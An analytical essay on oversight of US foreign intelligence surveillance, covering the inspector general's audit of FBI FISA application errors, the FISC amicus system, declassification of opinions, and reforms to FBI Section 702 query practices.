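The Page investigation was unusual, so its errors might have been too. To find out, the inspector general began a wider audit in December 2019. The FBI had filed 3,399 applications to monitor or search US persons in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. The auditors visited eight field offices and chose 29 applications by hand, keeping roughly the FBI's usual mix of terrorism and espionage cases. Because the sample was not random, its error rate cannot be projected onto the other applications.

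The auditors compared each factual statement with the documents in the Woods File. They did not look for missing facts, search for support elsewhere in FBI records, or judge whether an error was important. Even so, none of the 29 applications complied. The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of them, and in three of those cases did not know whether one had ever existed. The other 25 averaged about 20 possible problems each, and the worst had around 65.

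FBI field office lawyers then rechecked all 29 applications against the bureau's wider records, and the Justice Department reported 209 errors to the court. It classed four as material, meaning that they could have influenced the judge's decision on probable cause. In one of these, the FBI had written that the target expressed support for an organisation, without mentioning evidence that he or she had said so to provoke the police. The department classed the other 205 errors as non-material:

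| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the source document | 93 | The target returned from the country of concern (the file named a country on another continent) |
| Wrong date | 42 | A records check in November 2015 (the file said July) |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" (the original was "I'll be ready") |
| No support found anywhere | 17 | A relative of the target gave a source information (the file showed only that the source gave it to the FBI) |
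| Wrong source named | 15 | Information from social media (it came from an informant) |

In another 209 instances (coincidentally the same number), the Woods File lacked adequate support for a statement, but the FBI later found it elsewhere. These instances breached the procedure but were not evidence that the statements were false.

The FBI also checked whether it still had the Woods Files for more than 7,000 applications dating from January 2015 to March 2020. At least 183 files, or under 3 percent, were missing or incomplete, according to DOJ OIG (2021). In the audit, four of 29 files were missing. The audit's small, hand-picked sample may explain the difference, but the larger count also relied on what field offices reported about themselves.

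In November 2020 the government told the court that the FBI had accounted for all its Woods Files. An FBI official explained to the auditors that an incomplete file counted as "accounted for" if an office had rebuilt it before the internal deadline. The government did not include the number of files that had needed repair in its updates to the court.

### How much the errors mattered

The FBI stressed that few of the errors were serious. In the first 14 applications it rechecked, it counted 64 errors in about 2,651 factual statements (2.4 percent), one of them material. The Justice Department concluded that none of the 209 errors in the full sample undermined probable cause. One field office complained that agents were spending their time on "picture perfect Woods binders" instead of on facts that could affect the outcome. This complaint has some merit, since a mistyped quotation does little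 harm.

But the department was judging the importance of its own errors. The Office of Intelligence in its National Security Division decides whether an error is material, and it also drafts the applications and argues for them in court. Its classifications are open to question. For example, it treated placing a suspect's trip on the wrong continent as non-material, although the country was the reason for suspicion. The department reported two material errors in July 2020 and two more in October, after the court had asked further questions.

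Reviewers further from the investigation were stricter. In 30 instances, the auditors raised a problem that FBI field staff said was not an error, but the Justice Department's lawyers decided it was. One field office dismissed an omission as "subjective" and "not material to probable cause", but the lawyers classed it as material. These lawyers still worked for the applicant, so we cannot tell how many errors an outsider would have considered serious.

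The inspector general also objected to how the FBI and the department had described the results in public. An FBI press statement gave misspelled words and slightly wrong dates as examples of the non-material errors, but most were of other kinds. The FBI denied that it was tolerating mistakes and pointed out that the court had ordered it to assess which errors were material.

Neither side could show how common the problems in the Page case were, because the worst of them were omissions and the auditors had not looked for those. The audit is good evidence that the FBI often broke its own documentation rule, but much weaker evidence about how many people the FBI monitored without probable cause.

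### Years of results that nobody combined

The FBI could have found most of this without an inspector general. Its field office lawyers and the Justice Department were already checking a small number of approved applications for accuracy. Horowitz, then the inspector general, obtained 34 of their reports from the same eight offices, covering 42 applications between October 2014 and September 2019. The reviewers had found about 390 problems in 39 of those applications, even though the offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would check.

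None of the 34 reports classed a problem as material. But the Justice Department's lawyers were responsible for deciding that, and the FBI had not asked them about the problems its own lawyers had found, which were about 250 of the 390.

The general counsel's office at FBI headquarters received the reports but used those from field offices only to confirm that the reviews had taken place. Nobody there analysed the results together to see whether the Woods Procedures were working or which errors recurred. The Justice Department summarised trends in its own reviews, but it skipped 2015, and its three most recent summaries came out between 16 months and two years after the period they covered. The summaries did not try to explain why the errors were happening. A department official told the auditors that the department had no authority to make the FBI correct them.

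### What the court ordered and what changed

Eight days after the inspector general's report on Page, Judge Rosemary Collyer ordered the government to explain how it would make its applications reliable. FBI Director Christopher Wray responded with twelve changes, mainly new forms, checklists and training. The court appointed David Kris as amicus to assess them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, Kris considered the plan insufficient and called for more accuracy reviews, tougher discipline and a change in who signs the applications.

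In March 2020 Judge James Boasberg agreed that the FBI had to do more, barred officials facing disciplinary proceedings over FISA work from drafting applications, and required an attestation of accuracy with each new application. After the first audit findings, he ordered the government to identify the targets of the 29 applications, assess whether any misstatements were material, and report regularly on the Woods Files. The court was again relying on the government, this time to assess the government's own mistakes.

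By July 2021 the FBI and the department had adopted several stricter rules:

- Field agents who know the case now swear to the facts. Previously a headquarters manager did this, usually without knowing the case in any depth.
- Each application needs its own Woods File, normally an electronic one.
- Supervisors must check every fact, including in renewals. They must also attest that the Justice Department's lawyers have received any information that might cast doubt on the case.
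- FBI headquarters chooses which applications the field office lawyers will review. Previously those lawyers chose for themselves.

The department also planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications its lawyers would check. In May 2020 it had begun "completeness reviews", in which its lawyers look for important facts that an agent left out. Congress wrote similar duties of accuracy and disclosure into the 2024 law.

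These rules address the right problems, since an agent now has to disclose unfavourable facts as well as document favourable ones. The audit cannot show whether they reduced errors, because all 29 applications predate the changes. In September 2021 the FBI's general counsel wrote that compliance with the Woods Procedures had improved significantly, but gave no error rates. The government had sent the court a classified assessment of the new forms in June 2020. The FBI's later updates to the court were largely about new software, which by 2024 was fully in use for Secret material but not for Top Secret. Repeating the audit on applications filed since July 2021 would be a better test.

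### Why approved cases need an audit

When a reviewer depends on the applicant for the facts, someone else needs to audit approved cases, because strict review alone does not uncover facts the applicant left out. The auditor needs access to the applicant's own files to look for those omissions. Ideally, someone other than the applicant also decides which errors mattered.

Auditing every approval as thoroughly as the Page applications would be impractical. Comparing an application with its Woods File takes much less work but misses omissions. Completeness reviews fall in between, and the department carried out eight, covering 42 applications, in the six months to February 2021. Its officials said the reviews were time-consuming but had already proved useful. But the lawyers who conduct them belong to the same Office of Intelligence that drafts the applications.

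## Adding an outside lawyer to the surveillance court

In May 2006 the FISC approved a government request to collect Americans' phone records in bulk and store them at the National Security Agency (NSA). The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The court heard only from the government. The public did not learn of the programme until 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

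Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the government demand records that were "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. The surveillance court reasoned that because some call records would reveal people linked to such an investigation, the NSA could collect them all. An opposing lawyer could have made the obvious reply that almost any record is relevant on that reading. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York accepted a similar argument from the American Civil Liberties Union and ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Hearing both sides does not guarantee this result, since the trial judge in the same case had also heard both and ruled for the government.

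### Approving a programme instead of a warrant

A judge who wrongly approves one FISA application exposes one target and the people that target talks to. The phone records order applied a single reading of a statute to most people in the country. NSA analysts could search the records only with reasonable suspicion that a phone number was associated with a terrorist group, but the NSA itself decided when the evidence met that standard.

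The analyst could move from that first number to every number in contact with it, then to the contacts of those numbers, and then one step further. If each person was in touch with 75 others, a single search could reach about 422,000 people (75 × 75 × 75). Patel and Koreh take this estimate from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which also reported that the NSA started from about 300 numbers in 2012.

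The yearly approvals under Section 702 are also decisions about a programme, because the judge rules on general procedures and the agencies choose the targets. James Robertson, who served on the court from 2002 to 2005, said this work had turned the court into "something like an administrative agency". The comparison with search warrants, which reassured Congress in 1978, does not fit these decisions.

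A lawyer can challenge a reading of a statute without seeing the FBI's case files. An outside lawyer is therefore better suited to legal disputes about surveillance programmes than to applications like those against Carter Page, which were flawed because the FBI had left out facts.

### What the 2015 law requires

After the Snowden disclosures, members of Congress proposed a permanent office to oppose the government in the FISC, but they settled for something weaker. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the court keeps a list of at least five outsiders with expertise in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or a related field, and calls on them case by case.

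The judge must appoint one of them as amicus when, in the court's opinion, an application "presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge finds that an appointment is not appropriate. The law does not require the judge to explain this finding. The finding must go to the intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress, according to PolicyRisk's *§1873 Annual Reports*, a summary of the statute. The judge may also appoint an amicus in any other case, for example to explain a technology.

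An amicus can argue for privacy and civil liberties, and can offer technical information or anything else relevant to the question. But an amicus needs the appropriate clearance to see classified material, and is not entitled to everything the government holds on the matter. An amicus who loses cannot appeal, although the government can. The FISC can refer a legal question to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, a three-judge panel above it, but the 2015 law gave the amicus no power to request a referral.

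In April 2024 Congress extended the duty to appoint an amicus to cover the yearly Section 702 approvals, even when they raise no new legal question. The judge can still decline if an appointment is not appropriate or would probably cause undue delay. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* argues that the same law weakened amici in two ways. The court must now, as far as practicable, choose people with expertise in both privacy and intelligence collection, which shrinks the pool and favours former officials. Amici may also address only the issues that the court identifies. The second limit seems more damaging, because an outsider may be most useful for noticing problems that the judge has missed.

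Some early evidence suggests that the extension has had an effect. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, amici now comment on every yearly approval, and their participation led to extra limits on disclosing information about Americans during border vetting. The future of these approvals is uncertain because Section 702 has lapsed, and by 18 November Congress had not settled whether to restore it through the yearly defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

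### How often the court appoints an amicus

In the 35 years before 2013, the FISC and its review court are known to have accepted two amicus briefs, both in the same case. EPIC counts 29 amicus appointments from the 2015 law to the end of 2023. The official reports list nine for 2018, the year of the best-known case, and seven for 2024. The court received 352 applications in 2024, not counting Section 702 requests.

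These counts overstate the number of disputes because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts each person separately, and again if the case moves to the review court. Two cases seem to account for eight of the nine appointments in 2018. In 2024, the seven appointments went to five people, and no judge found that an appointment was inappropriate or would cause undue delay.

Nearly all the outside lawyers' known work has concerned programmes or general legal questions. EPIC found no case up to the end of 2023 in which the court had appointed one for an individual surveillance application. The court has made at least one such appointment since, in the case of the classified FBI technique that it refused to approve in January 2025.

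### Cases without an amicus

Patel and Koreh studied the first five years of the reform from the point of view of its advocates. They asked whether judges had appointed amici in all the critical cases and whether the court had become less likely to accept the government's position. They found limited success on both counts.

Patel and Koreh saw three published decisions as signs that some judges did not want help from an amicus. The first came in June 2015, within weeks of the new law. Section 215 had expired two days before Congress passed the replacement, and the government wanted to continue bulk collection during a 180-day transition. Judge Dennis Saylor agreed that this raised a novel or significant question but found an amicus "not appropriate", because he thought the question had only one reasonable answer. Patel and Koreh object that Congress had already decided when an amicus was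 needed, and that Saylor had treated "not appropriate" as if it meant "unnecessary". His reading also has a practical weakness, because a judge who has heard only one side is likely to find the answer more obvious than it is.

In December 2015 Judge Thomas Hogan ruled on the first application under the replacement programme, which limited the NSA to phone records within two steps of an approved number. He apparently did not consider appointing an amicus to advise on how to interpret the new limits, though Congress and campaign groups had argued about them for months. The NSA kept wide discretion over which numbers counted as connected. The programme later failed for another reason, after the agency disclosed in 2018 that it had been receiving records it had no authority to collect. The agency said it would delete everything gathered since 2015, and it suspended the programme in 2019.

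The third case began in 2016, when the court learned that NSA analysts had for years broken Section 702 rules that protect Americans' messages. Judge Rosemary Collyer criticised the agency's "lack of candor" and withheld her yearly approval for several months, but let collection continue under the previous one. The NSA then offered to stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. Collyer accepted in April 2017 and also let the agency search more of its data for information about Americans. She neither appointed an amicus nor made the required finding that one would be inappropriate.

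But the Collyer case also shows that the court can win a major concession without an amicus. It did so in 2011 too, when Judge John Bates ruled part of the NSA's collection unconstitutional and gave the agency 30 days to fix its procedures or stop. In both cases, the judge had learned that the NSA was collecting or searching messages in ways the court had not known about.

John Cline, a criminal defence lawyer on the panel, shared Patel and Koreh's concern about the lack of appointments. He resigned in December 2017 because the court had not given him a case in more than two years. Most of the other members had held senior government posts in national security or prosecution. Patel and Koreh do not doubt these members' ability to argue for civil liberties, but think the panel's makeup adds to the impression that the court is reluctant to hear such arguments.

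### When amici took part

Amici mostly lost their legal arguments. In November 2015, with an amicus taking part, the court let the NSA keep its old bulk phone records for limited purposes after collection had ended. In April 2016 the review court considered the digits people dial after a call connects, which may be a bank account number or a password. It ruled that the government could collect all of these digits when recording the numbers someone dials, provided investigators did not use any that were part of the communication's content.

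According to Patel and Koreh, the court made the government change its practices only when overwhelming evidence showed that it had broken the rules, and most of these changes were modest procedural requirements. Judges otherwise tended to defer to the government on national security. Earlier FISC decisions also limited what an amicus could achieve, and most of those had been made with no one arguing against the government.

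Much of the record is still secret. Patel and Koreh knew of amicus briefs in about thirteen cases but could read the briefs from only six, and many of the published rulings had long redactions. They saw a benefit even when amici lost, because judges had to answer the opposing arguments and the public could sometimes read the answer.

The possibility of an amicus might also have an effect, even if the court doesn't appoint one. The court sometimes tells the government that a draft application raises a new legal question and that it is considering an amicus. The government may then drop the request or rewrite it to avoid the question. Since 2017 the courts' yearly reports have noted such cases separately, and there were none in 2024.

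A withdrawal of this kind helps oversight if the government abandons a doubtful legal theory, because the target is protected. But it can also weaken oversight by letting the government avoid a ruling against it and try the theory again in a case with better facts. Counting withdrawals doesn't show which happened, and a study limited to rulings will miss both.

### The 2018 decision on FBI searches

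The best evidence for the reform comes from the yearly Section 702 approval in 2018. Congress had passed a law that January requiring agencies to record each term they used to search the data for information about an American. The FBI proposed to record all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. The government had also told the court about many FBI searches that broke the existing rules.

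Judge James Boasberg appointed three amici, Jonathan Cedarbaum, John Cella and Amy Jeffress. On 18 October 2018 he ruled that the FBI's record-keeping did not comply with the new law. He also held that its procedures for searching and handling the data violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. To fix this second problem, he pointed to the amici's proposal that FBI staff write down why a search for an American was justified before reading the contents of any messages it returned.

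The government appealed, and the court appointed the same three amici to argue against it. In July 2019 the review court upheld the ruling on record-keeping. That was enough to decide the appeal, so the court did not settle the constitutional question. The FBI then rewrote its procedures to include both the records and the written reasons.

In 2019, someone other than the FISC defended the FISC's decision on appeal. The government had faced no opponent at the hearing for the 2002 appeal, which it won. Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* describes twelve senior government lawyers attending that hearing. The judges had accepted two written briefs from outside groups but did not let the groups speak. One of the judges, Ralph Guy, remarked that a reader of the transcript might think the government's adversary was the FISC itself.

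It is hard to know how much the amici contributed to the 2018 result. Jeffress, the only amicus in the 2015 Section 702 review, had made a similar proposal then, that the FBI justify in writing each search for an American. Judge Hogan approved the FBI's procedures without it. By 2018 the court had a different judge, a new statute and much more evidence of improper searches.

The court learned of the improper searches from the Justice Department, which had checked some of the FBI's searches, and not from the amici. Boasberg might well have ruled against the FBI on that evidence without outside help, as Bates and Collyer had ruled against the NSA. The amici's clearest contribution was a specific remedy that was fairly easy to carry out, and that a judge might not have thought of or might have hesitated to impose alone. Boasberg did not accept their broader argument that each FBI search for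 an American should count as a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. The FBI's behaviour changed later, for several reasons.

### Publishing the court's opinions

The public could not read Boasberg's opinion until October 2019, almost a year after he wrote it. The 2015 law requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, to review every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and to publish as much of it as practicable. If national security prevents publication, the government must release a summary of the legal point.

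Before the Snowden leaks, the public had seen six decisions by the FISC and its review court. The government released 27 in the two years that followed, and another 45 in roughly the first five years of the new law. Publication matters for amici because they cannot appeal or speak freely about their cases. If an amicus loses and the opinion stays secret, nobody outside government knows that the question was open to dispute.

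The 2015 law set no deadline for declassifying opinions, so Congress added one of 180 days in 2024. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government missed this deadline in September 2026. The opinion is probably the court's ruling of 17 March 2026, since 180 days from that date ended on 13 September. That ruling renewed Section 702 collection for a year but raised concerns about filtering tools that could search for Americans' information, according to the newsletter Executive Functions, which cited the *New York Times*. In late October, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the government of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. Congress was then deciding whether to restore Section 702, so the public had to judge the programme without the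 court's latest assessment.

### Proposals for a full opponent

Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers. He concluded that amici had not substantially delayed the collection of intelligence, but had done little for privacy and civil liberties. He thought small changes to the panel would not help enough, so he proposed a permanent office of the FISA special advocate, whose staff would act as a genuine adversary to the government.

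A permanent office would have some advantages over a part-time amicus. Its lawyers would know the court's earlier decisions and could follow a programme from one year to the next, whereas an amicus serves only when a judge calls and only until the case ends. A judge would also find it harder to do without the office's lawyers.

Several 2013 bills would have created a similar office with powers to join cases, obtain some evidence from the government and appeal rulings. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2014 that a right to appeal might be unconstitutional, because federal courts normally hear appeals only from someone with a personal stake in the result. Other legal scholars disagreed.

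A more modest proposal came close to becoming law in 2020, when the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment by Senators Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy. It would have extended the presumption in favour of an amicus to sensitive cases, such as those involving political candidates, religious groups or the press. It would also have given amici more access to information and a way to ask for review by the higher court. Under these rules, an amicus might have taken part in the Page case but probably would not have found the FBI's omissions.

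Critics of a stronger advocate worry about delay. Saylor suggested in 2015 that expense or delay could make an amicus inappropriate. Chin's interviews are reassuring on this point, but they cover a small number of cases, mostly about programmes that the court reviews on a schedule. Including an opposing lawyer in each of several hundred individual applications, some of them urgent, would be a much greater burden.

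Bates made a different objection in 2014, when he was director of the courts' administrative office. He argued that the government would be less willing to share sensitive information with the court if it also had to share it with an adversary, so the judge might end up knowing less. The concern is reasonable, and security clearances only partly address it, since an agency may want to protect a source even from people with clearances. But a lawyer who appears without an opponent has a heightened duty to tell the judge about unfavourable facts, and the NSA's violations and the Page applications show that the government did not reliably meet that duty.

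Chin would also have the special advocate audit applications that the court had already approved. Surveillance could begin during the audit, which would avoid most of the delay, and the advocate would not work for the Justice Department. The advocate would still need access to the FBI's files.

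## FBI searches of Section 702 data before and after reform

Until 2021, an FBI agent usually did not need permission to search messages collected under Section 702 for an American's name. The agent decided whether the search met the legal standard, ran it and read the results. Justice Department lawyers checked a sample of searches afterwards. This is the closest match in surveillance law to an AI company reviewing its own releases, and it is well documented because auditors kept measuring the error rate while the FBI changed its procedures.

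The FBI can search only a small part of the Section 702 data. It receives messages only for targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3 percent of all targets in 2025, according to ODNI.

### The standard and how agents applied it

According to DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), a search must normally meet three conditions:

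- The person searching must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence.
- That person must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to retrieve it.
- The search term must be narrow enough to avoid bringing up other information unnecessarily.

An agent must have specific facts to justify a search, so searching for someone on a hunch breaks the rules. Searching for a misspelled name does too, because the agent has no facts about whoever the misspelling might identify.

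Until 2024, the FBI could also search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes. From 2018, it needed a court order before reading the results of some of these searches. As of September 2021, it had never asked for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations of the requirement.

Justice Department lawyers found few serious problems in the first years after Congress created Section 702. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, and they attributed many to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. Some agents ran a list of people through the data for one general reason, such as checking for derogatory information, without asking whether facts about each person justified the search. A batch tool made this easy by letting users enter many names under a single justification.

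The violations that the department reported in 2020 and 2021 included searches for:

- people arrested during the protests and unrest of summer 2020
- people suspected of taking part in the breach of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
- members of Congress

The agents had no specific facts suggesting that these searches would turn up foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The donor searches were a batch job, so one bad decision affected thousands of people.

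Many other violations were accidents. FBI systems searched several databases at once and included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so some agents searched it without knowing. The FBI had chosen this default to reduce the risk of missing a threat. Agents also had to label each search for an American, because the label triggered extra protections. In 2021 Justice Department lawyers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, and over 90 percent of them were searches for Americans that the user had not labelled as such.

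The FISC grew steadily less patient with these violations. In September 2021 it called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient". It also said the government's report that the FBI had made no crime-only searches for Americans in a three-month period "strains credulity".

### The reforms, 2019 to 2024

The first change came after the court ruled against the FBI in 2018. From 2019, FBI users who searched for an American had to give a reason before the system would show them any Section 702 content. But they could pick that reason from a drop-down list of common situations, such as the person's contact with a surveillance target. In 2021 the court doubted that choosing from a menu produced the statement of facts that the rules required. The CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center had required written explanations before the FBI did.

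In June and August 2021, the FBI changed its two main search systems so that they no longer included Section 702 data unless users chose to include it. It also added a reminder for users who might have left the data out by mistake. In June 2021, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more searches, and in September 2023 it extended this requirement to batches of every size.

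That autumn the FBI replaced the drop-down list with a box in which agents had to explain the facts in their own words. Agents still wrote the explanation after running the search, and auditors later found users who had managed to read the results without writing anything. In September 2023 the FBI fixed this by requiring the explanation before the search.

Since March 2022, the FBI's deputy director and a senior FBI lawyer have had to approve searches about politicians, candidates, political organisations and the news media. Searches about religious organisations and their prominent members need a lawyer's approval.

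The FBI introduced penalties in June 2023, after members of Congress asked what happened to employees who broke the rules. An employee who makes a negligent search loses access to FISA data until they retrain. After a second incident within 24 months, a lawyer must approve all of that employee's searches for two weeks to a year. A third leads to a review of whether the employee should have access at all. The FBI refers reckless or deliberate violations for disciplinary investigation.

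The April 2024 law wrote many of these rules into statute and added two demanding ones. A supervisor or lawyer must approve every search for an American in advance, unless the search could help prevent death or serious injury. The Justice Department must also audit, within 180 days, every search the FBI labels as a US-person query. The FBI went further than the law required and let only lawyers approve searches. Congress also banned most searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, and barred political appointees from approving batch or sensitive searches.

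### Which reforms the inspector general credited

Congress told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (OIG) to determine which changes had improved compliance. The OIG did not try to measure the effect of each change because so many had been introduced close together, but it considered several of them effective.

| Change | Main source of pressure | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data excluded by default (2021) | Justice Department leaders | Most accidental searches stopped, and the total fell immediately |
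| Lawyer approval for batches (2021) | The FBI itself, after repeated violations | Tens of thousands of improper batch searches in 2019–2021, but only two below the standard since September 2023 |
| Reasons in the agent's own words (2021) | FISC | Share of reviewed searches failing the standard fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 |
| Senior approval for sensitive searches (2022) | Justice Department leaders | Auditors found no sensitive search that failed the standard in the year after the 2024 law |
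| Ban on most crime-only searches (2024) | Congress | Improper searches of this kind almost disappeared |
| Lawyer approval for every search for an American (2024) | Congress | More than 99% of searches met the standard |

The inspector general credited written explanations because agents have to think about the standard before they search, and auditors can later see what the agent knew at the time. The inspector general thought training and penalties probably helped too. There was no clear evidence that a 2023 rule requiring field office leaders to hold compliance meetings at least twice a year had helped.

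The timing suggests that changes that took fairly little effort produced much of the improvement. The failure rate had already fallen by two thirds in 2022, well before the FBI needed approval for every search for an American. A new default takes an agent only a moment to follow, and it prevents mistakes that a reviewer would otherwise have to catch one by one.

Most of the pressure for change came from outside the FBI. The bureau introduced batch approval on its own initiative, but only after the department's lawyers had reported its violations to the court for years.

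The findings of the DOJ Office of the Inspector General cover only the first year of the 2024 law, which the office considered too short to show that the improvement would last. Its staff also accepted the judgments of the Justice Department lawyers who audit the searches, rather than examining individual searches themselves. Those lawyers work outside the FBI, but both they and the FBI answer to the Attorney General.

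### How often the FBI refused its own agents

The inspector general's report gives no figure for how often FBI lawyers refused to approve a search for an American. It has only rough recollections of how often the deputy director did. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said he had turned down several sensitive requests. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals.

The FBI recorded only the requests it approved, so nobody could check. The inspector general recommended recording rejected requests too, and suggested that a spreadsheet in the deputy director's office would be enough. The FBI declined, arguing that this would take resources without protecting privacy, since a rejected request never becomes a search. The inspector general replied that the records would help show whether the FBI was applying its standards consistently.

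Outsiders can calculate the FISC's approval rate, though it is hard to interpret, but they can't calculate one for the FBI's internal approvals. The little evidence available suggests that Abbate's review was substantive. He asked for more information, sent some requests back for narrowing, and rejected others because the FBI could get what it needed by less intrusive means. Some requests waited for weeks or months.

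This kind of review depends heavily on who does it. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee. The bureau says it appointed him to a career position through its usual process, so the ban on political appointees did not apply to him. One witness said he seemed at first to follow Abbate's approach. Bongino declined to be interviewed for the review.

### The number of searches

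The FBI's yearly count of searches for Americans runs from December to November. The figures below leave out repeated searches for the same term.

| Year to November | Searches for Americans | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

Other published figures for 2021 and 2022 are higher. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* gives up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022, and attributes part of the later drop to 57,094 to a new counting method. Comparing 200,000 with 57,094 overstates the 2023 fall. According to ODNI, the FBI began removing duplicates with its 2022 figures, and by that method the number roughly halved in 2023.

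The 2021 total is also a poor baseline because most of that year's increase came from large batches of searches in a single investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into US infrastructure. The 2022 figure was still 86 percent lower than the 2020 figure. The court saw no apparent explanation for the drop in late 2021 except the new default.

These are counts of search terms, not people, and one person may be searched by name, passport number and several email addresses. If even one term in a batch is a search for an American, the FBI also counts every other term in the batch that way.

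ODNI called the 2025 increase slight, although it was 34 percent. Some of it may have come from prosecutors' duty to give defendants relevant evidence. Searches for that purpose rose from 113 to 1,081.

### Violations in the first year of the 2024 law

Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans between April 2024 and April 2025. (This number includes repeats, so it is higher than the yearly totals above.) They found that 127, or 1.4 percent, broke the rules. Of those, 68 failed the three-part standard:

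- 37 contained typing errors.
- 13 were too broad, nearly always because the agent forgot to apply a limit that a lawyer had approved.
- 18 lacked sufficient facts.

Most of the other 59 violations were searches without a lawyer's prior approval, many of them in the first two months of the new rule. Seven of the 59 were searches that concerned the news media and needed the deputy director's approval. The agent who requested them had said so on the form, but the FBI lawyer who approved the request did not remind the agent to get the second approval, and the agent never got it.

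These results are good by the FBI's earlier standards. Only 18 of about 9,000 searches involved the kind of unfounded suspicion behind the earlier scandals, and at least one of those was a technical mistake. Prior approval can do little to prevent typing errors, because the agent makes them after the lawyer approves the search.

But the full audit covers only searches that agents label as searches for Americans. The department also sampled about 11,000 searches labeled as not for Americans and found that 66 of them, or 0.6 percent, were mislabeled. One user working from outdated guidance mislabeled 37 of those. The inspector general did not say how many searches carry that label in total, so we cannot estimate how many searches for Americans the full audit missed.

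### The filter that nobody counted

A more serious gap came to light in August 2024. The FBI's main search system had a filter that let an agent reviewing a foreign target's communications pick a name from a list of people who had been in contact with the target and read the messages between the two. If the person was American, the agent had in effect searched for an American's communications.

The FBI did not treat this as a search, so the system did not require a lawyer's approval or a written reason and kept no record of each use. The searches were missing from the published totals and the audit Congress had just made mandatory.

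The Justice Department's lawyers promptly told the court about the filter, then took several months to conclude that using it counted as a search. The FBI switched it off in early 2025, rebuilt it so that each use would count as a search, and turned it back on later that year.

The lawyers thought that most, though not necessarily all, uses of the filter had probably met the three-part standard if the original search had, because the filter only narrowed the results. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent with good reason to read a foreign suspect's messages may have no reason to single out one American among the suspect's contacts. Without records, nobody can check how often that happened.

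The department's auditors have no direct access to the search system. They work from logs that the FBI sends each week, so they cannot audit a search that leaves no log. They sometimes notice such features while watching agents work during field office visits. The problem may not be over, since the FISC reportedly raised concerns about filtering tools again in an unpublished March 2026 ruling.

### What critics and the government conclude

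Critics writing in Just Security argue that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown, so officials should not present 5,518 and 7,413 as proof that the 2024 law worked. They also point out that nobody has said how long the filter had been in use, so earlier totals may be incomplete too. Other search tools could have the same flaw.

The government views the record more favourably. ODNI attributes the low numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to caution among individual agents. The inspector general concluded from the department's audits that the FBI no longer seemed to be making widespread improper searches.

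The critics are right about the totals, and we cannot tell from the evidence how many Americans the FBI looked for in 2024. The filter casts less doubt on the improvement in compliance, because the failure rate also fell among the searches that auditors could see. The evidence supports the claim that agents now apply the standard better when they know they are searching.

Critics also argue that internal approval cannot replace a judge, however well it works, because the Fourth Amendment depends on a neutral decision-maker. In 2018, the FISC declined to treat each search of the data as a separate event under that amendment. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that searching the data for information about an American is a separate event, and the trial judge in that case later found such searches unconstitutional without a warrant.

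In 2023, three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended requiring FISC approval of the terms used to search for Americans, and the other two disagreed. Congress adopted several of the board's other recommendations in 2024, but an amendment to require a warrant fell one vote short in the House.

The FBI now runs far fewer searches, which weakens the government's earlier argument that a warrant rule would overwhelm the courts. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether the American had been in contact with a target. Just Security calculates from government statistics that this would eliminate 62 to 98 percent of warrant applications. Based on the 2025 search total, roughly 150 to 2,800 applications a year would remain. The FISC received 257 surveillance and search applications in 2025, so the extra work could be manageable or could increase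 its caseload more than tenfold.

A warrant rule would give the decision to an independent judge, but that judge would still hear only the FBI's side and rely on the FBI for the facts, as the judges did in the Carter Page case.

### Whether agents now search too little

Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that they were very worried about the fall in searches. They feared that agents were not making searches they should make, and that the FBI could miss a threat as a result.

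They suggested several reasons why agents might forgo searches. Agents have to write a justification and complete a long form for the lawyer. Two sets of auditors may then question them about the same search, which witnesses called "audit fatigue". Some agents also fear punishment for honest mistakes and talk of "FISA jail". Many searches find nothing, so an agent may decide that a search isn't worth the trouble.

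There is little evidence that reluctance to run searches explains why their number fell. No agent or analyst who spoke to the inspector general admitted to being reluctant, though they had heard of colleagues who were, and nobody had studied the cause of the decline. The penalties are also milder in practice than their reputation suggests. The FBI considered more than 800 violations between June 2023 and November 2024, found negligence in six, and referred one employee for a disciplinary investigation.

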